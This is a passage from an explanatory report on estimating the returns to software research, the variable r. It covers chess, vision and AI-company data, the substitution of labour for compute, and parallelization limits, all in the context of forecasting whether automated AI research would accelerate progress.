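log(growth rate of *A*) = log *θ* − *β* · log *A* + *λ* · log *I*

Each period supplies one data point, and an ordinary regression finds the *β* and *λ* that fit best. Dividing *λ* by *β* gives *r*. The method requires frequent measurements, and efficiency has to rise in every period, because a growth rate of zero or less has no logarithm. For example, US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues couldn't use regression on that data.

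Maximum likelihood estimation avoids this problem by adding random noise to the Jones law. The researcher computes how probable the observed history would have been under each candidate set of values for *λ*, *β* and *θ*, and keeps the set that makes it most probable. With plenty of data, this is the most accurate of the four methods if the researcher has chosen the right kind of noise. Software sometimes jumps ahead when somebody has a very good idea, and a model that allows only small fluctuations will not account for the jump correctly.

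The Jones law has three unknown constants, so solving for them takes at least four measurements of efficiency, and more once the law includes noise. For most kinds of software, the published record is a single average rate over a decade or two. Erdil and colleagues handled these cases with Bayesian inference, which starts from a spread of plausible values (the prior) and shifts weight towards the values that fit the data. Their prior for *r* was deliberately vague, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent range from 0.027 to 37.5. Even one observation narrows that range a lot, but it isn't enough to test whether the Jones law describes the field.

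### Computer chess, the best-documented case

Stockfish is an open-source chess program and one of the strongest in the world. Its developers have updated it frequently since 2013, and they test proposed changes on a shared system called Fishtest. Erdil and colleagues got 255 measurements of the program's strength and a daily count of completed tests from the project's public records. They used the test count to measure research effort.

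Chess strength comes in Elo points, which aren't a measure of efficiency. To convert them, Erdil and colleagues used the project's own data on how many points Stockfish gains when it gets more computing time:

efficiency factor = exp(Elo gain / 143)

By this formula, a gain of 99 points counts as a doubling, meaning that the old version would need twice the computing time to match the new one on the same computer. A gain of 300 points counts as an eightfold improvement. The formula is a simplification because it applies the same rate to weak and strong versions of the program. But it gives chess an advantage over most of the other fields, because it measures the computation needed to *run* the program, which is also what the threshold of *r* = 1 is about.

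Maximum likelihood estimation gave *λ* = 0.39 and *β* = 0.48, so *r* is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors are roughly normal, the 90 per cent range is 0.58 to 1.07. The best estimate is therefore just below the threshold, but the range extends just above it. Epoch AI puts more weight on this result than on those for other software because the data are much better, and treats it as weak evidence against a runaway acceleration.

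Chess also shows that simple division can be badly wrong. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so division gives an *r* of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value. Under the fitted law, 23 per cent growth in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent growth in efficiency. Stockfish improved much faster than that for a decade, but if the law is right, that pace would have slowed even if testing had kept growing at the same rate, so division overstates *r*.

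The chess estimate also has weaknesses. In 2020 the developers began using a small neural network to evaluate positions, and the program's efficiency jumped. Erdil and colleagues compared a version of the model in which testing affects progress with one in which it does not. They fitted both to the first 80 per cent of the data and used them to predict the rest. They chose the split so that the jump fell in the first part, because otherwise the comparison would have depended mostly on how well each version accounted for the jump. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the version in which testing affects progress. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that testing matters.

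The data also don't establish the direction of causation. Developers may run more tests when the program seems easy to improve, in which case testing and progress would rise together even if extra tests did little. Economists usually address this problem by finding a variable that changed the amount of research for an unrelated reason. Erdil and colleagues looked for one and didn't find a good one, so the true effect of testing could be larger or smaller than their estimate.

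### Four fields with one observation each

For the other software fields, Erdil and colleagues took an average rate of progress from earlier studies and counted the authors who had published in each field. Computer vision programs recognise images. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and the study measured how much experience the program needs. SAT solvers determine whether many logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The table also includes chess and the US economy for comparison.

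| Field | Period | Growth of efficiency | *r* by division | *r* from the fitted model | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
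| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | 55 per cent a year | 2.4 | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| US economy | 1948–2014 | 1.41 per cent a year | 0.27 | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |

The ranges for the first four fields are 90 per cent intervals. All four medians are above one, which suggests an acceleration, but three of the intervals extend well below one.

SAT solvers are the exception, with an interval entirely above the threshold. But that interval relies on a two-year doubling time that nobody measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the usual two-year doubling of hardware and an earlier study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Progress has been much faster on some SAT problems and much slower on others. The interval treats the doubling time as known, so it is too narrow.

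The estimate for computer vision gets the most attention because vision is the closest of these fields to modern AI. Its fitted value, 1.44, is almost the same as the 1.45 from simple division, but this isn't really independent confirmation. Erdil and colleagues chose a prior in which effort and efficiency typically both grow steadily, which is the condition under which division works. With only one average rate as data, the method was unlikely to detect the kind of error that division makes for chess. If division overstated *r* as much for vision as it did for chess, the true value would be about 0.5.

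Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated *r* for vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the central values of these estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research, *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

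The accuracy of that calculation depends on the values of *r*, and Ho and Whitfill are much less confident in them than the forecast might suggest. Their ranges are very wide and include values above and below one. For language models, they used the number of published papers in natural language processing as a proxy for the number of researchers, which is probably a poor guide to research inside a few large companies that keep much of their work secret.

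### The US economy and the missing exponents

Most research outside software appears to have much lower returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply in every case they studied. They estimated *r* at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues refitted the same data by maximum likelihood and got 0.25. If *r* is 0.25, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises productivity by 19 per cent.

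Falling research productivity doesn't by itself mean that *r* is below one. The best-known example in Bloom and colleagues' paper is the computer chip, where doubling the density of components now takes over 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is about four doublings of research effort. If density doubled every two years for four decades, it doubled about 20 times, which gives an *r* of roughly 5. Ideas got much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still came with about five doublings of density. The estimates of 0.3 for the economy and 5 for chips can't both be a guide to AI research, so the average over all of science is of little use here.

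The US data illustrate a general problem with estimating *λ* and *β*. Suppose efficiency doubles every year and effort grows by 0.8 doublings a year, so *r* is 1.25. The Jones law fits this history perfectly with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.4, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 0.8, or with *λ* = 0.25 and *β* = 0.2. It also fits perfectly with both at zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on efficiency. When both series grow at constant rates, no amount of extra data can distinguish these cases.

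Real series, though not perfectly smooth, are often smooth enough to make the two exponents hard to separate. In the US data, the logarithms of productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974. As a rule of thumb, a correlation of *ρ* multiplies the number of data points useful for separating the exponents by 1 − *ρ*², which is 0.051 here. The 67 years of data from 1948 to 2014 are then worth only about three independent observations, fewer than the Jones law requires.

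Erdil and colleagues' best fit was *λ* = 1.33 and *β* = 5.42, with standard errors of about 0.8 and 2.5. When they repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data, *λ* was negative in six of them, which would mean that hiring more researchers slows progress. They couldn't reject the hypothesis that research effort had no effect on productivity (*p* = 0.13). They note that there may be other good reasons to think research raises productivity, but these data support this only weakly.

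The ratio *r* is estimated more precisely than the two exponents that make it up. If we assume that *λ* is positive, the standard error on *r* is only 0.06. Smooth growth is therefore a serious problem for predicting the speed of an acceleration, which also depends on *λ*, but not for questions that depend on *r* alone, such as whether progress would accelerate at all. Chess is also unusual in that the number of tests rose and fell enough to separate the exponents, so its estimate has reasonably small errors on both.

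### Who counts as a researcher

All these estimates depend on a count of research effort, and there is usually more than one defensible way to count it. For chess programs, one could count the people working on the best programs, or everyone in the world who works on programs that play games. The narrow count leaves out people whose ideas the chess programmers borrowed, while the broad count includes people who contributed nothing to chess programs. In a young field, the narrow count also tends to grow much faster, because it starts from a handful of people.

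The vision estimate shows how much *r* can depend on which researchers are counted. Erdil and colleagues counted authors whose papers a database had tagged with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Deep learning grew from a small subject in 2012 to a huge one by 2022, and an *r* of 1.45 implies that this group grew by about 90 per cent a year. If we instead counted everyone in computer vision, and that larger group grew by 30 per cent a year, the same nine-month doubling time for efficiency would give an *r* of 3.5. The 30 per cent is invented, but a difference of that size between the growth of a field and that of its most fashionable branch wouldn't be surprising.

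Erdil and colleagues report that researchers can seldom choose a count of research effort by testing which one best explains the pace of progress, because often none does much better than assuming that effort has no effect. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light in their study because it has an excellent historical record. They left it out because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to the fall, and they didn't know how to count the research behind all of these.

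Measuring research effort in money instead of people can change the estimate of *r* just as much. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, starts with *λ* = 0.4, roughly the chess value, and an *r* of 1.25 for research labour, so *β* is 0.32. But the model tracks spending, and assumes that a 1 per cent increase in spending adds only about 0.35 per cent to research labour. This reduces *λ* to 0.14 and *r* to 0.44 when both are measured with respect to spending.

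The two figures are consistent, since extra money partly goes into higher wages and the extra people it attracts may be less productive than existing researchers. Only the labour figure suits the simple model of self-improvement, because a company that runs more copies of an AI researcher on its own chips doesn't have to outbid anyone for them. Someone who took the 0.44 from the model's table of defaults without noticing its unit would predict that progress slows, when the same assumptions imply that it accelerates.

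A count of authors also leaves out computing power, and AI companies were buying far more of it for experiments during these years. If the extra experiments produced part of the gains, research effort grew faster than the number of authors, and *r* is lower than an estimate based on authors alone.

### Adjusting the estimates for AI research

None of these fields is exactly the one forecasters care about, so some forecasters adjust the raw numbers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson do this most explicitly in Forethought's report on automated AI research. They define *r* as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so their definition agrees with the one used above.

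They start with the estimates from Erdil and colleagues, giving the most weight to the estimate of 1.4 for vision, and mention a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI that found a value at least as high for language models. They also make a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the numbers of US programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an *r* of about 4. They are right to advise especially great caution about this estimate, because few programmers spend their time improving basic algorithms.

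Eth and Davidson then raise the estimate for two reasons:

- **Other kinds of software improvement multiply the gains from training.** Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools make a finished model more useful, and other methods make it run faster. If training efficiency doubles every eight months and these improvements also double a model's output every eight months, the combined gain doubles every four months. With the same growth in effort, *r* is twice as high. They allow up to a factor of two for this.
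- **Better software makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper.** They allow up to another factor of two for this.

With these changes, their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4. They lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year, while the loop they study has to run on a fixed stock of chips.

The adjustments are in reasonable directions, but their sizes are guesses, and together they affect the estimate more than the data do. The initial evidence leaned towards acceleration, but the final range is centred on exactly one on a logarithmic scale, so it leans neither way.

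Eth and Davidson's *r* includes the benefit of smarter AI researchers, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count that benefit separately from the returns to research, as part of how research effort responds to capability. A forecaster who multiplied this *r* by the other two terms of Cunningham's condition would therefore count the benefit twice.

Eth and Davidson conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration is "at least decently likely" if AI automates AI research and hardware stays fixed, though they say nobody can be confident either way. They expect *r* to fall eventually, because there must be a point beyond which research can't get any more out of a fixed set of chips. They see no good reason for that limit to be only slightly above human level. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* therefore uses the distance to the limit as a separate input, along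 with *r* and the initial speedup when AI takes over the research.

A value of *r* below one wouldn't necessarily mean slow progress in the first year. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, *r* is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with a year of current progress from software and hardware together.

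### What the efficiency estimates imply

For today's language models, the most direct approach is to divide the recent estimates of growth in software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect the figures needed for the latter: total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of developing models.

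Suppose staff grew 2.5-fold a year, experimental compute grew as fast as the stock of chips, and salaries were a third of the budget. Averaging the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale, weighted by budget share, gives a threefold increase in research effort each year. This estimate is rough because many employees aren't researchers and the calculation omits the compute used to run AI systems as researchers. A company could check the result from its accounts by subtracting the growth in the prices of what it buys from the growth in its research budget. Nobody outside has a suitable price index for this, because computing gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

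The table below shows what *r* would be if effort tripled or doubled each year. No study has published these values, which were calculated for this comparison by dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of effort growth. The efficiency rates are those that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | Basis of the rate | Part of training | *r* if effort triples | *r* if effort doubles |
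|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | first phase | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, leading models | first phase | 0.83 | 1.32 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, rounded | first phase | 1.0 | 1.58 |
| 3.5-fold | Whitfill and colleagues | all training | 1.14 | 1.81 |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's guess | all training | 2.1 | 3.32 |

If research effort triples, the published efficiency rates alone put *r* anywhere from 0.37 to 2.1. To keep up the pace, each doubling of efficiency would require more than six times the research effort at the lower end of that range, but only about 1.4 times as much at the upper end. Ho and colleagues' original figure of 2.7-fold gives an *r* of 0.90, which implies fading progress, but rounding the figure to 3 raises *r* to the threshold of 1. The 95 per cent interval around their figure, 1.8- to 6.3-fold,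 corresponds to an *r* between 0.54 and 1.68.

The five rows measure different things. Three of the rates cover only the first phase of training, but the growth in effort covers everyone, including people who work on later phases. Dividing these rates by that growth probably gives too low an *r*, because it counts those people's work but not the progress they made. The last two rates avoid this mismatch but are much less certain. If much of the measured progress came from running existing designs at a larger scale, the low rate for small models in the first row may be closer to what research alone can do on fixed chips.

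Simple division overstated the returns for chess, and it could also overstate all the values in the table. The error is probably smaller here, since efficiency and effort in AI have both grown fairly steadily for years, while Stockfish's testing rose and fell. But an overstatement even half as large as the one for chess, by a factor of about 1.5, would put every row except the last below one if effort triples.

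Much of this uncertainty comes from missing records that companies could supply. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish their research spending on people, experiments and running AI systems, and the training compute of models released since 2024. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures to regulators and independent auditors, partly to get better estimates of *r* before AI does most of the research.

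## Researchers, parallel work and experimental compute

Even complete accounts from the AI companies wouldn't show what a larger research staff could achieve with the same chips, because the companies hired people and bought chips at the same time. Whenever the number of researchers grew a lot in a year, so did the number of experiments. If software efficiency tripled that year, the cause could have been the people, the chips, or both.

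Whitfill and colleagues forecast METR's time horizon with a model in which software progress depends only on experimental compute. In this model, extra AI researchers add nothing, and halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute spending, which slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI will reach a 50 per cent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and get the same equation, as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. So the historical record fits a model in which extra researchers are useless about as well as it fits one in which they contribute much of the progress.

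The two models' predictions differ when only labour grows, and it could grow enormously. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens (fragments of text) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if that token count is off by a factor of ten. This assumes that expert-level AI needs about as much computing power to run as today's models.

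### How easily labour replaces compute

The *elasticity of substitution*, written *σ*, measures how well one input can replace another. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute, and a company looks for the cheapest way to get the same amount of research. If it then uses twice as much compute per researcher as before, *σ* is 1. If it uses four times as much, *σ* is 2, and if it uses only 41 per cent more, *σ* is 0.5. Inputs are called substitutes when *σ* is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

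The usual formula for research effort, *F*, is:

*F* = (*γ* · *K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + (1 − *γ*) · *L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

*K* is experimental compute, *L* is labour, and *γ* is the weight on compute. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* · *L*^(1−*γ*). The table shows the factor by which research effort increases when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two.

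| *σ* | Labour doubles | Labour grows 100-fold | Labour grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A hundredfold rise in labour therefore multiplies effort by 30 if the inputs substitute easily and by about 2 if they don't. Doubling labour gives nearly the same result in the top four rows, so a company that has only made its teams somewhat bigger would have trouble telling which row it was in. If labour and compute both triple, effort triples whatever *σ* is, so the years when both grew together provide little evidence about *σ*.

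The 0.7 in the table is an estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage in which Epoch AI used this estimate to illustrate the danger of a compute bottleneck and added that it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Manufacturing is a poor guide here because AI researchers can need less compute if they think harder about which experiments to run, while factory workers can't usually reduce their need for machinery in this way.

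The threshold for acceleration depends on *σ* as well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out the conditions for AI doing all the research on fixed chips:

- If *σ* is above 1, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, as in the simplest model.
- If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's weight has to be above 1. With a weight of one third on labour, *r* has to be above 3.
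- If *σ* is below 1, no value of *r* is enough. Progress accelerates only if improvements get *easier* to find as software gets better, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the middle condition to their estimates of *r*. They guessed that compute has a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the estimates by two thirds and puts all the central values below one.

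### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure *σ* from how AI companies responded to prices. Wages and the price of compute have moved very differently, so the companies' choices might show how willing they are to substitute between researchers and compute. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

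Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data provider PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job postings, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They then measured how much compute per employee rose as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

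The answer depended on how they measured compute. With total research compute, *σ* was 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute. But a company with bigger models may need bigger experiments, so they also tried using the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models. This gave a *σ* of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a *σ* of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

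An invented example shows how the same history can produce both results. Over several years, wages stay flat and the price of compute falls tenfold. A company doubles its staff and increases both its research compute and the compute of its largest model 200-fold.

If the input is measured as raw compute, its price fell by a factor of ten and the company now uses 100 times as much per employee. That is a strong response, with a *σ* of 2. If the input is measured as full-size experiments, its price rose by a factor of 20, because each experiment now takes 200 times as much compute at a tenth of the price. The company runs half as many of these experiments per employee, which is a weak response, with a *σ* of about 0.23.

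Whitfill and Wu reran both versions on different parts of the data and with different prices:

| Data used | *σ* for total research compute | *σ* for frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case. That description fits the last row less well, because 0.89 is on the other side of 1, the dividing line between substitutes and complements, though it is close enough to 1 that the difference could be noise.

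The bigger weakness is that they had no yearly figures for research compute. They set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of frontier-size experiments a company can run is then constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the frontier regression, so the regression's close fit (it explains 98 per cent of the variation) is less impressive than it looks.

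Whitfill and Wu say that the total-compute version has somewhat better data, but that adding training compute to it changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if it were correctly specified. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. Some research probably needs tests near full size, and some, such as speeding up a finished model, clearly doesn't, so there may be no single *σ* for all research.

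### How much compute goes on experiments

Better figures for the split have since appeared for three companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind its released models. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

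| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation, and models that the companies never released. For OpenAI, this was more than nine times the spending on final runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed a ratio of one third. This error would bias their *σ* if the true ratio drifted over the decade, but not if it stayed constant, and three snapshots can't show which happened.

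These are shares of spending. The shares of computation may differ, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. Denain and Wu had also expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what worked for the leaders. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

OpenAI's split implies that a company short of experimental compute couldn't get much more by giving up final training runs. If OpenAI had moved all the money it spent on those runs in 2024, its spending on everything else would have risen by only about 11 per cent. The large share spent outside final training runs also shows that companies value experiments highly at the current mix of people and chips. Estimating what experiments would be worth to a company with a hundred times the labour requires *σ*.

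### Software and hardware moving together

A more indirect argument that labour and compute are complements is that, in several fields, software has improved at roughly the same pace as the hardware available to it, both before and after deep learning became dominant. If researchers could easily make up for a lack of hardware, software should sometimes have improved much faster than hardware. Their consistently similar rates of improvement suggest that each depends on the other.

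The match is looser than it sounds. Linear programming software doubled in efficiency only about a third as often as hardware did, and SAT solvers match hardware only because Erdil and colleagues inferred one rate from the other. A match can also have a common cause, since a field that attracts money gets more people and more machines. The two would then grow together even if either could have replaced the other. And larger training runs can make new algorithms worth using, which ties software to hardware through training compute rather than through experiments.

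Another reply is that past progress is weak evidence of how sparingly researchers could use compute if they had to. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiments to hold back progress even with abundant AI labour, but thought this labour could learn much more from the same chips. It could remove subtle bugs before a run starts, stop unpromising runs early, test ideas at smaller scale, and favour improvements that need no large experiments. Their guesses for the overall speedup ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a lot of uncertainty, which leaves open whether experiments would be a serious bottleneck.

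The table of *σ* values leaves out the possibility that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If software efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and may also be able to run each experiment with half the compute. In that case both inputs double, so effort doubles whatever *σ* is, and the threshold is back at *r* = 1.

This escape doesn't work in Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, because a company that uses its better software to train better models needs as much compute as before for a full-size test. It could work for a company that kept its models at the same capability and focused on reducing the compute needed to train them. But experiments consist largely of training, while AI labour consists of running finished models, and the compute needed for each may not fall at the same rate.

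### Too many researchers at once

Even with plenty of chips, a bigger team loses some of its extra effort to duplicated work. In the Jones law, *λ* measures this loss. If *λ* is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in research effort speeds up progress tenfold.

The two losses compound. With *σ* at 2, multiplying labour by 100 multiplies effort by 30 and the pace by about 5.5. With *σ* at 0.5, it roughly doubles effort and raises the pace by only 41 per cent.

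Forecasts often include one of these losses and not the other. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for duplication and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations, but explicitly leaves out bottlenecks in experimental and training compute. If experiments do hold research back, the chance of such an acceleration is lower. (That model also has a *σ*, of 0.61, but it describes how well one research task substitutes for another.)

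Phil Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, thinks that a constant *λ* is too optimistic. Under the Jones law, a company can progress as fast as it likes by adding enough researchers, however small *λ* is. If a team needs eight months to double software efficiency and *λ* is 0.5, about 1.2 billion times as much effort would double it in ten minutes. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Trammell finds this implausible because people have to identify, build and test improvements in several rounds, and adding more people doesn't remove the wait between rounds.

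Trammell therefore adds a limit on how much research effort anyone can use at once. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Trammell thinks past research rarely reached this limit because researchers were scarcer than ways to use them. Automation could supply more researchers than there are ways to use them.

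The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the standard forecast holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology being improved, progress still accelerates, but later and more gradually. If it rises just fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, which then levels off. In this model, an *r* above one is still necessary for acceleration on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient.

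Two things limit parallel work in AI. First, training is a long sequence of computations in which each step depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten any of them. Second, a million AI researchers are useful only if they have different plans and learn from one another's results, but copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

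Trammell still thinks automation will probably produce a technological explosion, and lists reasons why AI teams could do better than human ones. New copies need no training period and can share code and results immediately. They could get smarter much faster than people do, and developers could eventually make them more varied than any human team. Trammell argues that delay is possible and that nobody has measured the quantity that determines whether it happens.

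Small experiments with AI agents show returns falling quickly. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), 20 agents working independently achieved 60 to 94 per cent of the gain from about 100, depending on the task. Organising the agents into teams, a small-scale example of Trammell's parallelization technology, increased the returns. Between the 10th and the 20th agent, each addition raised the score by 1.27 per cent in teams and by 0.64 per cent without them.

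*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four agents in parallel helped on three tasks out of four. On a programming-contest problem, they beat a single agent by 21 per cent. They brought no gain on the task of improving nanochat, a small open language model, which is a little worrying because that task is the most like AI research. Letting the agents communicate didn't stop their progress from levelling off.

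*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula relating the performance of AI research agents to their number and the time they have. The formula fits closely and has diminishing returns to both, but the researchers chose a type of formula that has diminishing returns, so the close fit is only mild evidence for them.

None of this gives a value for *λ* in real research, because the problems are short and fixed, and even a single agent eventually runs out of improvements to make on a fixed problem.

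### Testing the trade-off directly

Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that forecasters had learned most of what they could from the existing data, and proposed three kinds of experiment. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data, and Patel and Han have since run a very similar experiment. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, researchers could use small experiments in place of expensive ones. Mohri and colleagues have run this test for web text filtering, and found that the gain from filtering shrank with scale.

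The remaining proposal bears most directly on *σ*. A company would give its researchers different compute budgets at random and compare how much each improves the software. Randomising removes the correlation between research labour and compute that confounds the historical data. Whitfill and Wu said in August 2025 that they planned trials of this kind. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that randomises both labour and compute among the data they would like to see, and noted that it would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of people or, cheaper still, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

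The closest thing to such a trial is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which holds compute fixed and changes who decides how to use it. *TasteVal* gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The models and experts designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder did all the programming. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

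So better judgement can replace a good deal of experimental compute, at least on problems with quick feedback. But the experiment changed the quality of the researchers, not their number, so it doesn't measure *σ*. The contestants also ran one experiment at a time. As Jaffe and Sherburn point out, a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only gives more experiments per round, so the 2.3 may not apply to a company running thousands of chips in parallel.

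An experiment to measure *σ* would also need to change the amount of labour by a lot. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling a team's labour raises its effort by 33 per cent if *σ* is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if *σ* is 2, and ordinary differences between teams could easily be larger than that gap. With ten times the labour, effort rises 1.8-fold if *σ* is 0.5 and 4.3-fold if it is 2. Most companies couldn't hire ten times as many people for an experiment, but they could run ten times as many AI agents.

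## Extending human-era returns to more capable researchers

Self-improvement would make every AI agent more capable and also increase the number of agents. Running ten times as many agents would show only what a larger research staff can achieve.

Researchers' ability hardly changed over the period that historical estimates of *r* cover, so we can't work out from those estimates what a researcher far more capable than any person would have found.

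### Trends that constant minds produced

Yudkowsky made this point about Moore's law in 2013. He had once asked the inventor Ray Kurzweil why a chart of computing power showed progress continuing at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer became a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil answered, on the spot, that the trend would continue because of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers thinking at human speed had produced the trend and engineers who thought faster should speed it up.

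He gave the extreme case of a mind running a million times as fast as a human one, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds and live through the time between Socrates and Alan Turing in under 21 hours. It is hard to believe that such minds would still need 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

However, thinking is only part of the work. Yudkowsky accepts that physicists who thought faster would mostly spend longer waiting for their particle accelerators. He replies that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that in most fields people's thinking is scarcer than equipment. It is doubtful that this applies to AI research, where the chips run all night.

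Moore's law is also less constant than the argument suggests, because the number of engineers rose about 18-fold while their ability stayed the same. The trend therefore shows the effect of adding people. It supports the claim that the pace depends on the researchers, but doesn't measure how strongly it depends on their ability.

The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a statistical pattern may not hold after a change in the behaviour that produced it. Economists in the United States had observed that unemployment fell when inflation rose. When the central bank tried to use this relationship by accepting more inflation, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the relationship broke down. A value of *r* measured on human researchers may likewise not hold after they are replaced.

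The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's main opponent in this debate, distrusts the alternative. He argues that once we leave measured trends behind, we can invent any number of hidden quantities, and that detailed stories about the future have a poor record. He instead compares advanced AI with past jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. In 2008 he concluded that the next jump would bring a doubling time of a week to a month. Yudkowsky replies that everyone who uses this method picks a different set of past events and gets a different result.

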